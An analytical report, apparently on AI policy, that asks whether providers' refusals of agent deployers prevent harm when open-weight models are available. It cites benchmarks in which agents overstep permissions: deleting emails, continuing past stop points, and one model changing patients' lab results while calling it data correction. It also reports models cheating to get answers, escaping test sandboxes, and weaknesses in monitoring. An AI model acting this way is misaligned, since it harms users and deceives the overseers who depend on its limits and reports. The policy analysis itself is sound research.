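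Closed models can also be jailbroken. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A provider can fix such a vulnerability for all its customers at once, but no developer can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Self-hosting deployers can add a filter, such as Mistral's open-weight Shieldstral, which checks text and images against rules in plain language, but they can also switch it off.

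### Do open models overstep more often?

An agent can exceed its instructions even when nobody asks it for anything harmful. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which agents had done so. In one example, a user asks which emails could be deleted, and the agent deletes some of them. Each task had a permitted solution, but the forbidden action was also technically possible. The researchers ran four models in three agent programs.

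Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The one open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had the highest rate at 23.7%, compared with 19.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is real but modest, and it depends on the set-up. In Anthropic's agent software, GLM-5.3 overstepped in 19.2% of runs when set to reason at length, slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol when set to reason briefly (19.9%). The tasks also had a five-minute deadline, so the results may be weak evidence of how an agent would behave over months.

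Pressure to hit a target is closer to the shop agent's situation. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach a target only by breaking a rule it has been given. Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only gives it an incentive to. In one scenario, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. The open-weight MiniMax-M2.7 changed the laboratory results of 25 other patients and described this as correcting data errors.

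In the current version of the benchmark, the five closed models broke the rules in between 0% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 62.8% (Grok 4.20) of runs. The seven open models ranged from 16.2% (Llama 4 Maverick) to 43.8% (Qwen3.6-27B). Both groups average about 31%, so the choice of model matters more here than whether its weights are public. A deployer whom Anthropic refuses would probably end up with an agent that breaks the rules more often, while a deployer who leaves Grok for almost any of these open models would get one that breaks them less often.

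*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 648 tasks, each with a tempting shortcut that the agent had no permission to take, so the rates are far higher than in ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only closed model tested, took a forbidden shortcut in 57% of runs, and five open Qwen models did so in 43% to 61%. All six completed at least 90% of their tasks. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs but completed just 27% of its tasks. Its low rate may reflect limited ability rather than restraint, since the models that completed the fewest tasks generally overstepped least.

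In some of these shortcuts, the agent carried on after it should have stopped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this at least once on 20% of the tasks, and the Qwen models on 11% to 22%. An owner who relies on a model's training to enforce a time limit would take a considerable risk with either kind of model.

Zhang and colleagues found no link between how many tasks an agent completed and how often it overstepped. But nearly all their agents completed more than 80% of the tasks, so the study couldn't show how overstepping changes as a weak model becomes a capable one. If greater skill does make agents overstep more, open models would become less restrained as they caught up with closed ones.

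*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign of an advantage for closed models. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in which the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other, for example because two records contradict each other. The 11 closed and 6 open models did about equally well when they should act, but the closed ones were 9.4 percentage points better at holding back. However, the open models all ran in OpenClaw, while the closed ones ran in their own developers' software, which could explain some of the difference.

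Both open-weight and closed models have also escaped test environments. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 used a configuration flaw to reach the internet during a cybersecurity test, without causing direct harm. OpenAI's closed models did far more damage when they escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Single incidents can't establish which kind of model escapes more often.

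### Pausing, asking and stating the limits

The deployer keeps the agent's software after a provider's refusal, and that software may have more effect than the model on how often the agent oversteps. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. Agents in OpenHands, a program that asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% in three more permissive programs. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the program.

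Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenHands, but in their tests its agents overstepped in 18.1% of runs, hardly better than the 19.6% and 19.7% for the other two programs. The advantage that Qu and colleagues measured therefore probably comes from pausing for approval rather than from anything else about OpenHands. *SNARE* (2026), which builds on the work of Qu and colleagues, reports an overstepping rate of 19.5% on harmless coding tasks across four agent programs and five models, close to the overall figure from Zhang and colleagues.

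An agent can also ask its user before taking a doubtful step. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since more cautious agents may ask more. Agents also often asked too late. In 214 of the 313 runs in which they both asked a question and overstepped, they asked nothing until after the first forbidden action.

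The owner of the profit-seeking shop agent has set it up to work with little supervision, so if it asked for approval, it would have to wait for an answer or go ahead without one. Pausing for approval makes an agent safer largely by making it less autonomous, so a deployer who wants an agent to run day and night has a reason to turn the pauses off, whichever model it uses.

Writing clear instructions takes less effort. When Qu and colleagues told Claude Code exactly what it was allowed to do, it never overstepped in the scenarios they used for this comparison. When they removed only that passage, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs. They consider stating the limits a flaw in a test, because the agent no longer has to work them out, but a deployer can benefit from stating them. The shop owner could write "spend no more than $500 a day and open no new accounts" into the instructions for GLM-5.2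 as easily as for Claude, though a limit at the bank would be more reliable.

### Monitoring and revocation

These results support the objection that leaving a provider removes few of an agent's limits. Providers generally don't ask whether an agent has a budget or an end date, so a deployer who leaves isn't avoiding such a check. Most limits depend on the deployer, and closed models overstep their limits too. There seem to be no public figures on how often providers cut off agents for lacking limits.

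The objection is largely right about setting limits, but it leaves out what happens when an agent misbehaves. A provider has a record of the agent's requests, at least for a while, and can stop the agent against its owner's wishes. With self-hosted weights, the owner decides whether to keep any records. Privately hosted models send no data back to a provider, which UK AISI counts as a benefit, and for a hospital or a law firm it is. But it also means that no AI company can discover that the shop's agent has begun to deceive its suppliers.

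Monitoring would miss much of the overstepping anyway. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 37% of the runs in which agents overstepped were on tasks where the forbidden action caused no direct harm to safety or privacy. Filters that look for harmful content would be unlikely to flag those runs. A provider also can't tell from a deleted email whether the user gave permission to delete it. Monitoring is more useful against fraud, break-ins and other conduct that looks wrong regardless of the owner's instructions.

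A provider can revoke an agent's access to the model after a complaint from a bank or a victim, even if the provider hasn't noticed anything itself. Once the agent runs on self-hosted weights, the victim has to find its owner or the company that rents out the machine. Most owners would presumably switch off an agent that was cheating people in their name, since they could be liable. Losing the provider's power to revoke access therefore matters most when the owner approves of what the agent is doing or has stopped paying attention.

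An agent that leaves the provider also escapes model retirement, which limits forgotten agents even though it wasn't designed as a safeguard. When a provider retires a model, any agent still set to use it stops working until someone updates its settings. A forgotten shop agent on a closed model would probably halt within a few years, even if it paid all its bills. Nobody can retire self-hosted weights, so an agent running on them could keep trading for as long as the server worked and the shop covered the server's rent.

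## How does the size of the gap change what vetting is worth?

Refusing deployers prevents the most harm when they have no good alternative. As open-weight models approach closed ones in capability, more refused deployers switch to them and can do more after switching, so refusal prevents less harm. The average gap can mislead, however, because a particular harm depends on whether open models have the specific ability it requires. Until they do, vetting delays that harm, and the delay is most useful if someone uses it to prepare.

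### How much harm a refusal prevents

A simple formula, not taken from any published study, gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose a provider refuses a group of deployers who would have done some harm on its closed model if nobody had monitored them. A share *s* of them switch to an open-weight model, where they do *r* times as much harm as they would have done on the closed one. The group then does s × r times the original harm, so refusal prevents a share of 1 − s × r.

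When the gap is wide, perhaps 30% of the refused deployers substitute and do 40% as much harm. Then s × r is 0.12, and refusal prevents 88% of the harm. When the gap is narrow, perhaps 80% substitute and do 90% as much harm, so refusal prevents only 28%. The table gives the prevented share for these and other values.

| | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.3 | 88% | 79% | 73% |
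| s = 0.5 | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| s = 0.8 | 68% | 44% | 28% |

As the gap narrows, more refused deployers switch to open models because switching becomes profitable. Suppose the online shop's profit-seeking agent earns $5,000 a month on a closed model, before the cost of the model. Hosted GLM-5.2 would cost the owner about $1,380 a month. If the agent earned only a fifth as much on GLM-5.2, the owner would lose money by switching and would probably give up. If it earned three-fifths as much, the owner would clear $1,620 a month and would probably switch. Each refused deployer has a break-even point like this, and each improvement in open models moves more of them past it.

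The same improvements raise r, since an agent that is better at running a shop is usually better at cheating its customers. When s and r rise together, their product grows by a larger percentage than either one. If both go from 0.5 to 0.7, s × r nearly doubles, from 0.25 to 0.49.

Even a very good open model would not make every refused deployer switch. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examine a related argument, that a company can safely weaken its safeguards once a competitor offers an equally capable model with weaker ones. For misuse, this argument holds only if bad actors know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues question the first two conditions, noting that moving from a closed model to an open one may be relatively costly, and think the third is unlikely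 to hold.

The same conditions affect refusals. Ignorance and switching costs keep s below one. A deployer with access to both kinds of model could also use the closed model for the hardest steps and the open model for any steps the closed one refuses. A deployer refused access to the closed model loses that combination, even if the open model is nearly as good.

The formula treats all refused deployers alike, which probably makes refusal look better than it is. If only three in ten substitute but those three would have done 80% of the harm, s is effectively 0.8. And r can exceed one if losing the provider's monitoring increases harm more than losing capability reduces it.

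### Refusal or monitored access

A provider can also admit a deployer and monitor it. Let *m* be the share of the harm that remains under monitoring. Refusal leads to less harm than monitoring only when s × r is below m.

Suppose monitoring would stop half the harm, so m is 0.5. With the wide gap, refusal leaves 12% of the harm and monitored access leaves 50%, so the provider should refuse. With the narrow gap, refusal leaves 72% and monitored access still leaves 50%, so the provider should grant monitored access.

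For harms that filters rarely catch, m is close to one. For example, if monitoring left 90% of the harm from a shop agent's small deceptions, refusal would be better even with the narrow gap.

The value of monitoring also depends on how the provider uses it. Suppose the provider detects a harmful deployer after a fifth of the harm and closes the account, and the deployer is then as likely to substitute as if it had been refused at the start. With the narrow gap, the total harm is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.72, or about 78% of the original, compared with 72% if the provider had refused at the start. In this model, monitoring that leads only to bans therefore can't beat an early refusal as long as s × r is below one. To do better, monitored access has to reduce harm while the deployer stays, for example by blocking individual requests or making the deployer more careful. OpenAI did something like this with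 AI Dungeon, when it kept serving the game but made Latitude filter it.

Providers also refuse harmless deployers. Suppose a provider has 100 applicants whom it can't tell apart. Five would each do $100,000 of harm without monitoring, and monitoring would halve that. The other 95 are harmless and each lose $1,000 if the provider refuses them. In the table, that loss falls to $700 and then to $250 as the gap narrows, because harmless deployers can switch to open models too.

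| Gap | s × r | Harm after refusal | Loss to harmless deployers | Total cost of refusal | Cost of monitored access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.12 | $60,000 | $95,000 | $155,000 | $250,000 |
| Medium | 0.40 | $200,000 | $66,500 | $266,500 | $250,000 |
| Narrow | 0.72 | $360,000 | $23,750 | $383,750 | $250,000 |

With the medium gap, refusal prevents more harm than monitoring, but the extra harm prevented is smaller than the loss to harmless deployers who are refused. A provider that could pick out the five harmful applicants would avoid that loss, so better vetting can justify refusals at a narrower gap. The example assumes that monitoring never hinders harmless deployers, which isn't always true. Hugging Face had an account and still couldn't get closed models to analyse the attack on its systems.

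### Abilities that only closed models have

Some harms require a specific ability. If only closed models have it, a refused deployer can't cause that harm with an open model, and r is near 0. Once an open model has the ability, r moves towards 1. So r can vary widely between harms, even for the same average gap between two models.

CAISI's ability scores, 800 points for the open DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1,260 for the closed GPT-5.5, can illustrate this. The table uses CAISI's formula to estimate how often each model would succeed at tasks of four difficulties. If the harm happens only when the task succeeds, r is the open model's chance of success divided by the closed model's.

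| Difficulty of the task | DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds | GPT-5.5 succeeds | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 91% | 99% | 0.92 |
| 800 | 50% | 93% | 0.54 |
| 1,200 | 9% | 59% | 0.16 |
| 1,600 | 1% | 12% | 0.08 |

The gap is 460 points in every row, but r falls from 0.92 to 0.08 as the task gets harder. Refusals would barely affect the easiest of these harms, but they would prevent over 90% of the hardest even if every refused deployer switched to an open-weight model.

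How far open models lag also depends on the threshold. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that by July four public closed models had completed it, and that the open-weight Kimi K3 had done so once in ten runs. An open model crossed this threshold about three months after the first closed one, although Barry puts the average lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Yet in the same tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 never reached the last stage of an exploit, which the strongest closed models reached about half the time.

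Kimi 2.5, an earlier release, was similarly uneven. It came out in late January 2026, about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, independent evaluators found it competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but not as good at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

An attacker who can keep trying may cross a threshold sooner. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs and the best closed models in six or seven, so r would be about 0.15 for an attacker with a single attempt. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 65% with Kimi K3 and almost 100% with the best closed models. That raises r to 0.65 without any improvement in the open model. But one success in ten runs is weak evidence, and AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders. Defenders on a real network might notice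 the first failed attempt.

Open models still lack other abilities. Only GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both closed, have completed Zero Energy, a better-protected network in which AISI planted no way in. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. For a harm that required this much skill, r would be close to zero today, so refusing a dangerous deployer would prevent nearly all of the harm.

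Some harms the shop's profit-seeking agent could do, such as writing fake reviews or misleading suppliers, require only ordinary abilities. Open models have had these abilities for a long time, so r is probably near one for such harms. Breaking into a well-defended competitor's database would require much more skill. A provider that refuses the shop's owner might therefore prevent most of the break-ins it would otherwise have made possible, but hardly any of the fake reviews.

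### Why the gap can last while refusals lose their effect

Open models can stay four months behind and still gain one harmful ability after another. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how this happens as better chips and training methods make it cheaper to train a model of a given quality. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

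As training costs fall, more people can afford to train a model with a given ability (the *access effect*), and a developer can train a better model for the same money (the *performance effect*). Pilz and colleagues imagine an ability, Capability X, that requires a certain level of performance. The largest developers reach it first, then companies with moderate budgets, and finally individuals. By then the largest developers have moved on to more advanced abilities.

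In the formula, the access effect pushes r towards one for any given harm, while the performance effect creates new harms for which r is still near zero. Providers can therefore lose all control over older abilities even if the lag stays constant. Vetting is mainly useful against harms that require abilities closed models have gained recently.

The strongest objection to applying this account to open-weight models is that it assumes people can use only the models they train themselves. A shop owner could never afford to train a large model but can download one published by a well-funded developer. Pilz and colleagues recognise this and drop the assumption later in the paper. Publishing weights gives everyone earlier access at the same time, so the main barrier becomes the cost of running the model rather than training it, which can still be high for a model as large as Kimi K3. Dropping the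 assumption changes who gains an ability and when, but it doesn't undermine the two effects.

Closed models can also permanently lose their advantage on tasks where better performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. If open models already write fake reviews that nobody can distinguish from real ones, a better closed model adds little, so its release won't make refusing a deployer effective again.

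### What a few months of delay are worth

Refusing dangerous deployers can still delay a new harm until an open model has the necessary ability. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can see what the best models will soon let bad actors do and ends when models with the same ability are widely available.

Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. A government that wants to know how fast the best models are improving can watch the few developers able to train them. One that wants to keep a particular hacking ability from criminals has to control more people every year, because models with that ability keep getting cheaper to build. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon required less and less uranium, until the authorities had to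 watch anyone with a large plot of land. Toner therefore favours short delays over attempts to restrict an ability indefinitely, and wants governments and companies to spend the time on defences, such as helping power grid operators improve their security and screening orders for synthetic DNA. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case, arguing that the spread of AI becomes harder to control as more developers can build it.

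Suppose a hospital group needs ten months to replace vulnerable software and starts when a closed model can first attack it. If open models gain the same ability six months later, the hospitals are exposed for four months. If the lag is only three months, they are exposed for seven. If researchers predicted the ability three months before the closed model had it, and the hospitals started work then, those exposures would shrink to one month and four months. If the hospitals did nothing, a longer lag would only postpone the attacks.

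Developers of open models can also lengthen the buffer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened wider access through its API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Some of the co-authors work at Z.ai and were describing their own company's decision.

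The strongest objection is that the buffer may be too short. Toner expected the lag to be months or years, but AISI's July 2026 estimates for cybersecurity were only four to seven months. Many organisations can't replace old systems that quickly. Toner acknowledges this risk and adds that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models better at hacking. Defenders with access to stronger closed models may be able to find and fix weaknesses sooner. But Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields favour attackers even when defenders have better models, and biology may be one of them.

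The events of October 2026 suggest that defenders do use the time, but may not have enough of it. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of disclosures of critical software vulnerabilities that some people called "Black October". Lambert's best guess was that more people and money were going into repairs, and he took reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system was working. But he expected the number of newly found vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. The wave came about six months after Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones. If open models follow closed ones by six or seven months, the buffer for that generation was running out while defenders were still making repairs.

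Toner limits the argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience of adapting when criminals get new tools, but no experience with uncontrolled machines that are more capable than humans. Adaptation buffers are therefore a weaker reason to delay unbounded agents if the worry is that an agent might escape its owner's control, rather than that the owner might misuse it.

### Commey's model of who gets delayed

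A restriction can delay defenders more than attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer's choice between publishing a powerful model and restricting access to it. A provider that refuses deployers makes a similar choice on a smaller scale, since some of them may be defenders.

In Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries, such as criminal groups or state agencies, obtain an adequate substitute after a random time T_S, and defenders after a random time T_D. Both times follow exponential distributions, with yearly rates λ_S and λ_D, so an actor's chance of finding a substitute in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has been looking, and its average wait is 1/λ years. Each rate combines several routes, including theft, access bought through an intermediary and foreign open-weight models. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70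 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

To compare the two groups, Commey adds up the time each has access and gives later years less weight, using a discount rate ρ. The expected total is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)). With an illustrative discount rate of 0.05, the calculation is:

- adversaries: 0.95 / (0.05 × 1.00) = 19.00 discounted years
- defenders: 0.70 / (0.05 × 0.75) = 18.67 discounted years

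Restriction therefore gives adversaries an access advantage of about 0.33 discounted years, or four months. Commey's own discount rate of 0.35 reduces this to about 0.18 years. Without discounting, the advantage would be about 0.38 years, the difference between the two average waits. The discount rate changes the size of the advantage but not who has it, because restriction favours adversaries exactly when they substitute faster than defenders.

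That result doesn't show that a developer should publish the model. After a year, an adversary with Commey's rate still has a 39% chance of having no substitute, and a defender has a 50% chance of having none. Opportunistic attackers, who are deployers with a low s in the formula for refusals, may have hardly any chance of finding a substitute, so publication gives them almost the full benefit of the model. A restriction can do a lot of good by stopping them even if it barely slows a state agency.

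Commey also examines whether selected defenders can get a useful head start if they receive the model early. They have to put their defences in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the model. If defenders deploy at rate μ and publication comes after τ years, the chance that they manage this is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

At Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5 per year, defenders need just under five months on average to deploy. A one-year window then gives them about a 70% chance of a head start, and a four-month window about 50%. In a less favourable case, defenders need two years on average and adversaries find a substitute in three months. A one-year window then gives defenders a head start only 11% of the time, and an endless one hardly improves on that. A long restriction is therefore no evidence that defenders have gained a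 head start, which depends on whether they deploy faster than adversaries find a substitute.

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of input values, open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6%, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones.

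Opportunistic misuse had a particularly large effect on the ranking. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% of those in the highest. The speed at which adversaries substitute mattered less. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of the combinations in the slowest quarter and in 12.9% of those in the fastest.

The model assumes that the developer keeps to its announced policy, that rates of finding a substitute stay constant, that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, and that a substitute is either adequate or useless. It measures welfare by adding up benefits and harms over time, along with one-off losses, so the analyst has to supply the size of the loss from a catastrophe. Commey notes that nobody has measured the most important inputs, such as how long each group needs to find a substitute.

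The assumption of independence fits open-weight models badly, because attackers and defenders can download a new release, such as a Kimi model from Moonshot AI, on the same day. Commey acknowledges leaving such common shocks out of the analysis. After such a release, adversaries keep an advantage only if they can start using the new model sooner, perhaps because they have the hardware and don't need a hospital board's approval.

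### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The formula 1 − s × r compares a refusal with what would have happened anyway. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to publishing weights. It defines the *marginal risk* of an open model as how much the model increases misuse beyond what was already possible with closed models or older technology, such as web search.

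Kapoor and colleagues propose estimating marginal risk in six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and who might carry it out, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily new defences could deal with the increase, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found that six left the analysis incomplete. In a preliminary analysis in early 2024, they judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities and high for sexual images of people made without their consent. The judgement about vulnerability searches predates the models that can attack whole networks, and they expected such judgements to change as models improved.

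Judging vetting by marginal risk means not counting harms that a refused deployer would cause anyway. The strongest objection is that the baseline keeps rising. If every new model adds 5% to the risk from the one before, each release looks almost harmless, but after 12 releases the risk is 80% higher. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that small additions could eventually lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries judge systems against a stable baseline instead.

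As of October 2025, at least six AI companies' rules took the rising baseline into account by referring, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models when assessing marginal risk. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without them, though OpenAI promised to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Williams and colleagues fear that the least careful company could set the standard for everyone.

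Refusals can fail in the same way. If each provider and inference host accepts a deployer because another would, their combined decisions keep s high. Suppose r is 0.9 and 80% of refused deployers find another company that accepts them or host a model themselves. One provider's refusals then prevent 28% of the harm. If the other companies also refused them and only 20% self-hosted, the refusals together would prevent 82%. A provider that considers only its own marginal effect will overlook this difference.

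Once an open-weight release raises the baseline, that can't be undone. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore argues that developers shouldn't judge an open release only against earlier ones. However, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) points out that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others continue with weaker safeguards. Reporting both comparisons would help. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state whether they are comparing a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

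Marginal risk is least useful for assessing agents that might escape control. Kapoor and colleagues don't consider AI takeover, and Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than selling access. But Williams and colleagues point out that such risks can add up across models. If one model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, a second could double that chance, so the second isn't harmless just because the first already exists.

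The same reasoning applies to separate agents. Suppose 100 unbounded agents each have an independent 1% chance a year of escaping control, whichever model they run on. The chance that at least one escapes in a year is about 63%. If providers refuse all 100 and 80 of the deployers switch to open-weight models, that chance falls only to 55%. If 30 switch, it falls to 26%.

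## Which deployers does vetting still stop?

Provider vetting still stops people who don't want an agent badly enough to look for another model, and it restrains firms that depend on the provider for other work. It does much less against organised criminals, who can use open-weight models or buy resold access to closed ones, and against states, some of which can build their own models.

The table gives ratings, based on judgement rather than measurement, of how much each obstacle to self-hosting matters to five kinds of deployer and how much each kind of deployer wants to move to self-hosting after a refusal.

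| Deployer | Money and hardware | Lack of skill | Need for reliability | Legal exposure | Motive to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists and careless users | Serious | Serious | Minor | Minor | Usually weak |
| Small firms | Serious | Serious | Serious | Moderate | Depends on the profit |
| Large firms | Minor | Minor | Serious | Serious | Usually weak |
| Organised criminals | Minor | Moderate | Minor | Minor | Strong |
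| States | Minor | Minor | Varies | Minor | Strong, even without a refusal |

### Hobbyists and careless users

Few hobbyists could afford a server for a large model or keep one running. But hosted access to an open model can cost as little as $36 a month, even for a busy agent, and takes little work to set up. Having little reason to switch probably stops more hobbyists than any technical obstacle does.

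Careless users have even less reason to switch to an open-weight model. Someone who tells an agent to make money and forgets to set an end date would probably add one if a provider asked, without the provider having to refuse service. However, customers can now get general access to the main closed models without describing their agents, so providers rarely ask.

The closest evidence on hobbyists comes from OpenClaw. When Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw agents under its subscriptions in April 2026, users had a financial reason to switch and a ready-made guide to open models. They also cared enough about their agents to complain about the bill, so they were probably more willing to switch than a careless user would be.

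### Small firms

A shop that relies on an agent loses sales whenever the agent's server fails, and few small firms employ anyone who could fix it at night. Most would therefore pay a host to run the agent, and the host can monitor it and ask the firm its own vetting questions. Small firms also have little legal reason to prefer one model to another, because the owner is liable for the agent's contracts and lies whichever model it uses.

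Small security firms have a stronger motive to use open-weight models, because AI providers restrict the work these firms sell. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of security exploits. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 only temporarily, then released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

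Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai argued smaller security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools. The company was promoting its own product, but Hugging Face had turned to GLM-5.2 in July for a similar reason. When vetting shuts out a legitimate security firm, the main effect may be that the firm uses another model.

### Large firms

A large firm can afford the servers and the people to run them, and it may already be using an open model when a provider turns down one of its agents. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that businesses like open models because they can run them locally, retrain them and combine them, usually at a lower cost.

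A provider can still put pressure on such a firm if the firm uses its models for other work, as OpenAI's suspension of Delphi over the Dean Phillips chatbot showed. A bank that moved a refused trading agent to its own servers might worry about losing the account its programmers use. Its auditors, insurers and regulators might also ask why it went ahead after a provider objected. This pressure doesn't depend on open models being less capable, so vetting could continue to influence large firms even if open models caught up completely. But it only works if the provider or a regulator finds out about the agent.

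Large firms also have to explain their agents' mistakes. The AI security research company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model also cheated to reach correct answers. Closed models overstep their instructions too, but a compliance department would probably hesitate over findings like these.

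### Organised criminals

Some of the clearest evidence on criminals comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, an NCSC blog post from November 2026, describes a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined automated tools, originally made for testing an organisation's own defences, with either cheap open models or illegally resold model access. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent of these tools.

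People can avoid vetting by buying resold access to a closed model, because the provider has checked only the reseller. The provider can still monitor the requests and close the account. The NCSC named open models and resellers together, so its warning doesn't show how much of the rise came from each.

The rise also doesn't mean that AI gave criminals new abilities. The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, that their activity was easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of it. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of vulnerabilities being found. Both observations could be right if criminals are using AI partly for attacks they would have attempted anyway. In that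 case, open models have added less harm than the rise in AI-assisted attacks suggests.

Criminals have little trouble with most of the obstacles to self-hosting. They are already breaking the law, a successful attack can pay for weeks of server rent, and they can tolerate many failures. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes JadePuffer, a ransomware attack (locking up a victim's data and demanding payment) in which an AI agent rewrote its own attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. A specialist at the security company Sysdig thought that someone with no ransomware skills could do much the same. But the agent may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and it left the victim's data unrecoverable. A criminal can move on to the next victim after such errors, but a shop whose agent put an invented account number on its invoices would soon be in trouble.

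A lack of skill may still hold back less experienced criminals. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, argues in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that the skill needed for a complete attack used to stop most would-be attackers and now stops fewer. Vetting is probably most effective against less experienced criminals because they have the fewest alternatives. As open models become easier to use, more of these criminals will be able to switch to one after a provider refuses them.

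Some criminals don't need to switch to open-weight models. Lawfare reports that a single hacker used two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. The research group OALABS reconstructed the attacks from the hacker's files. Lawfare also judged that open-weight models speed up the work of expert attackers but can't run whole campaigns for them. Irregular's later results fit that judgement fairly well. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

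### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Anthropic argued in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that GLM-5.3 had changed what a criminal could do without a closed model. It compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. It concluded that, about five months after the April announcement, anyone could download a model with strong abilities of the same kind.

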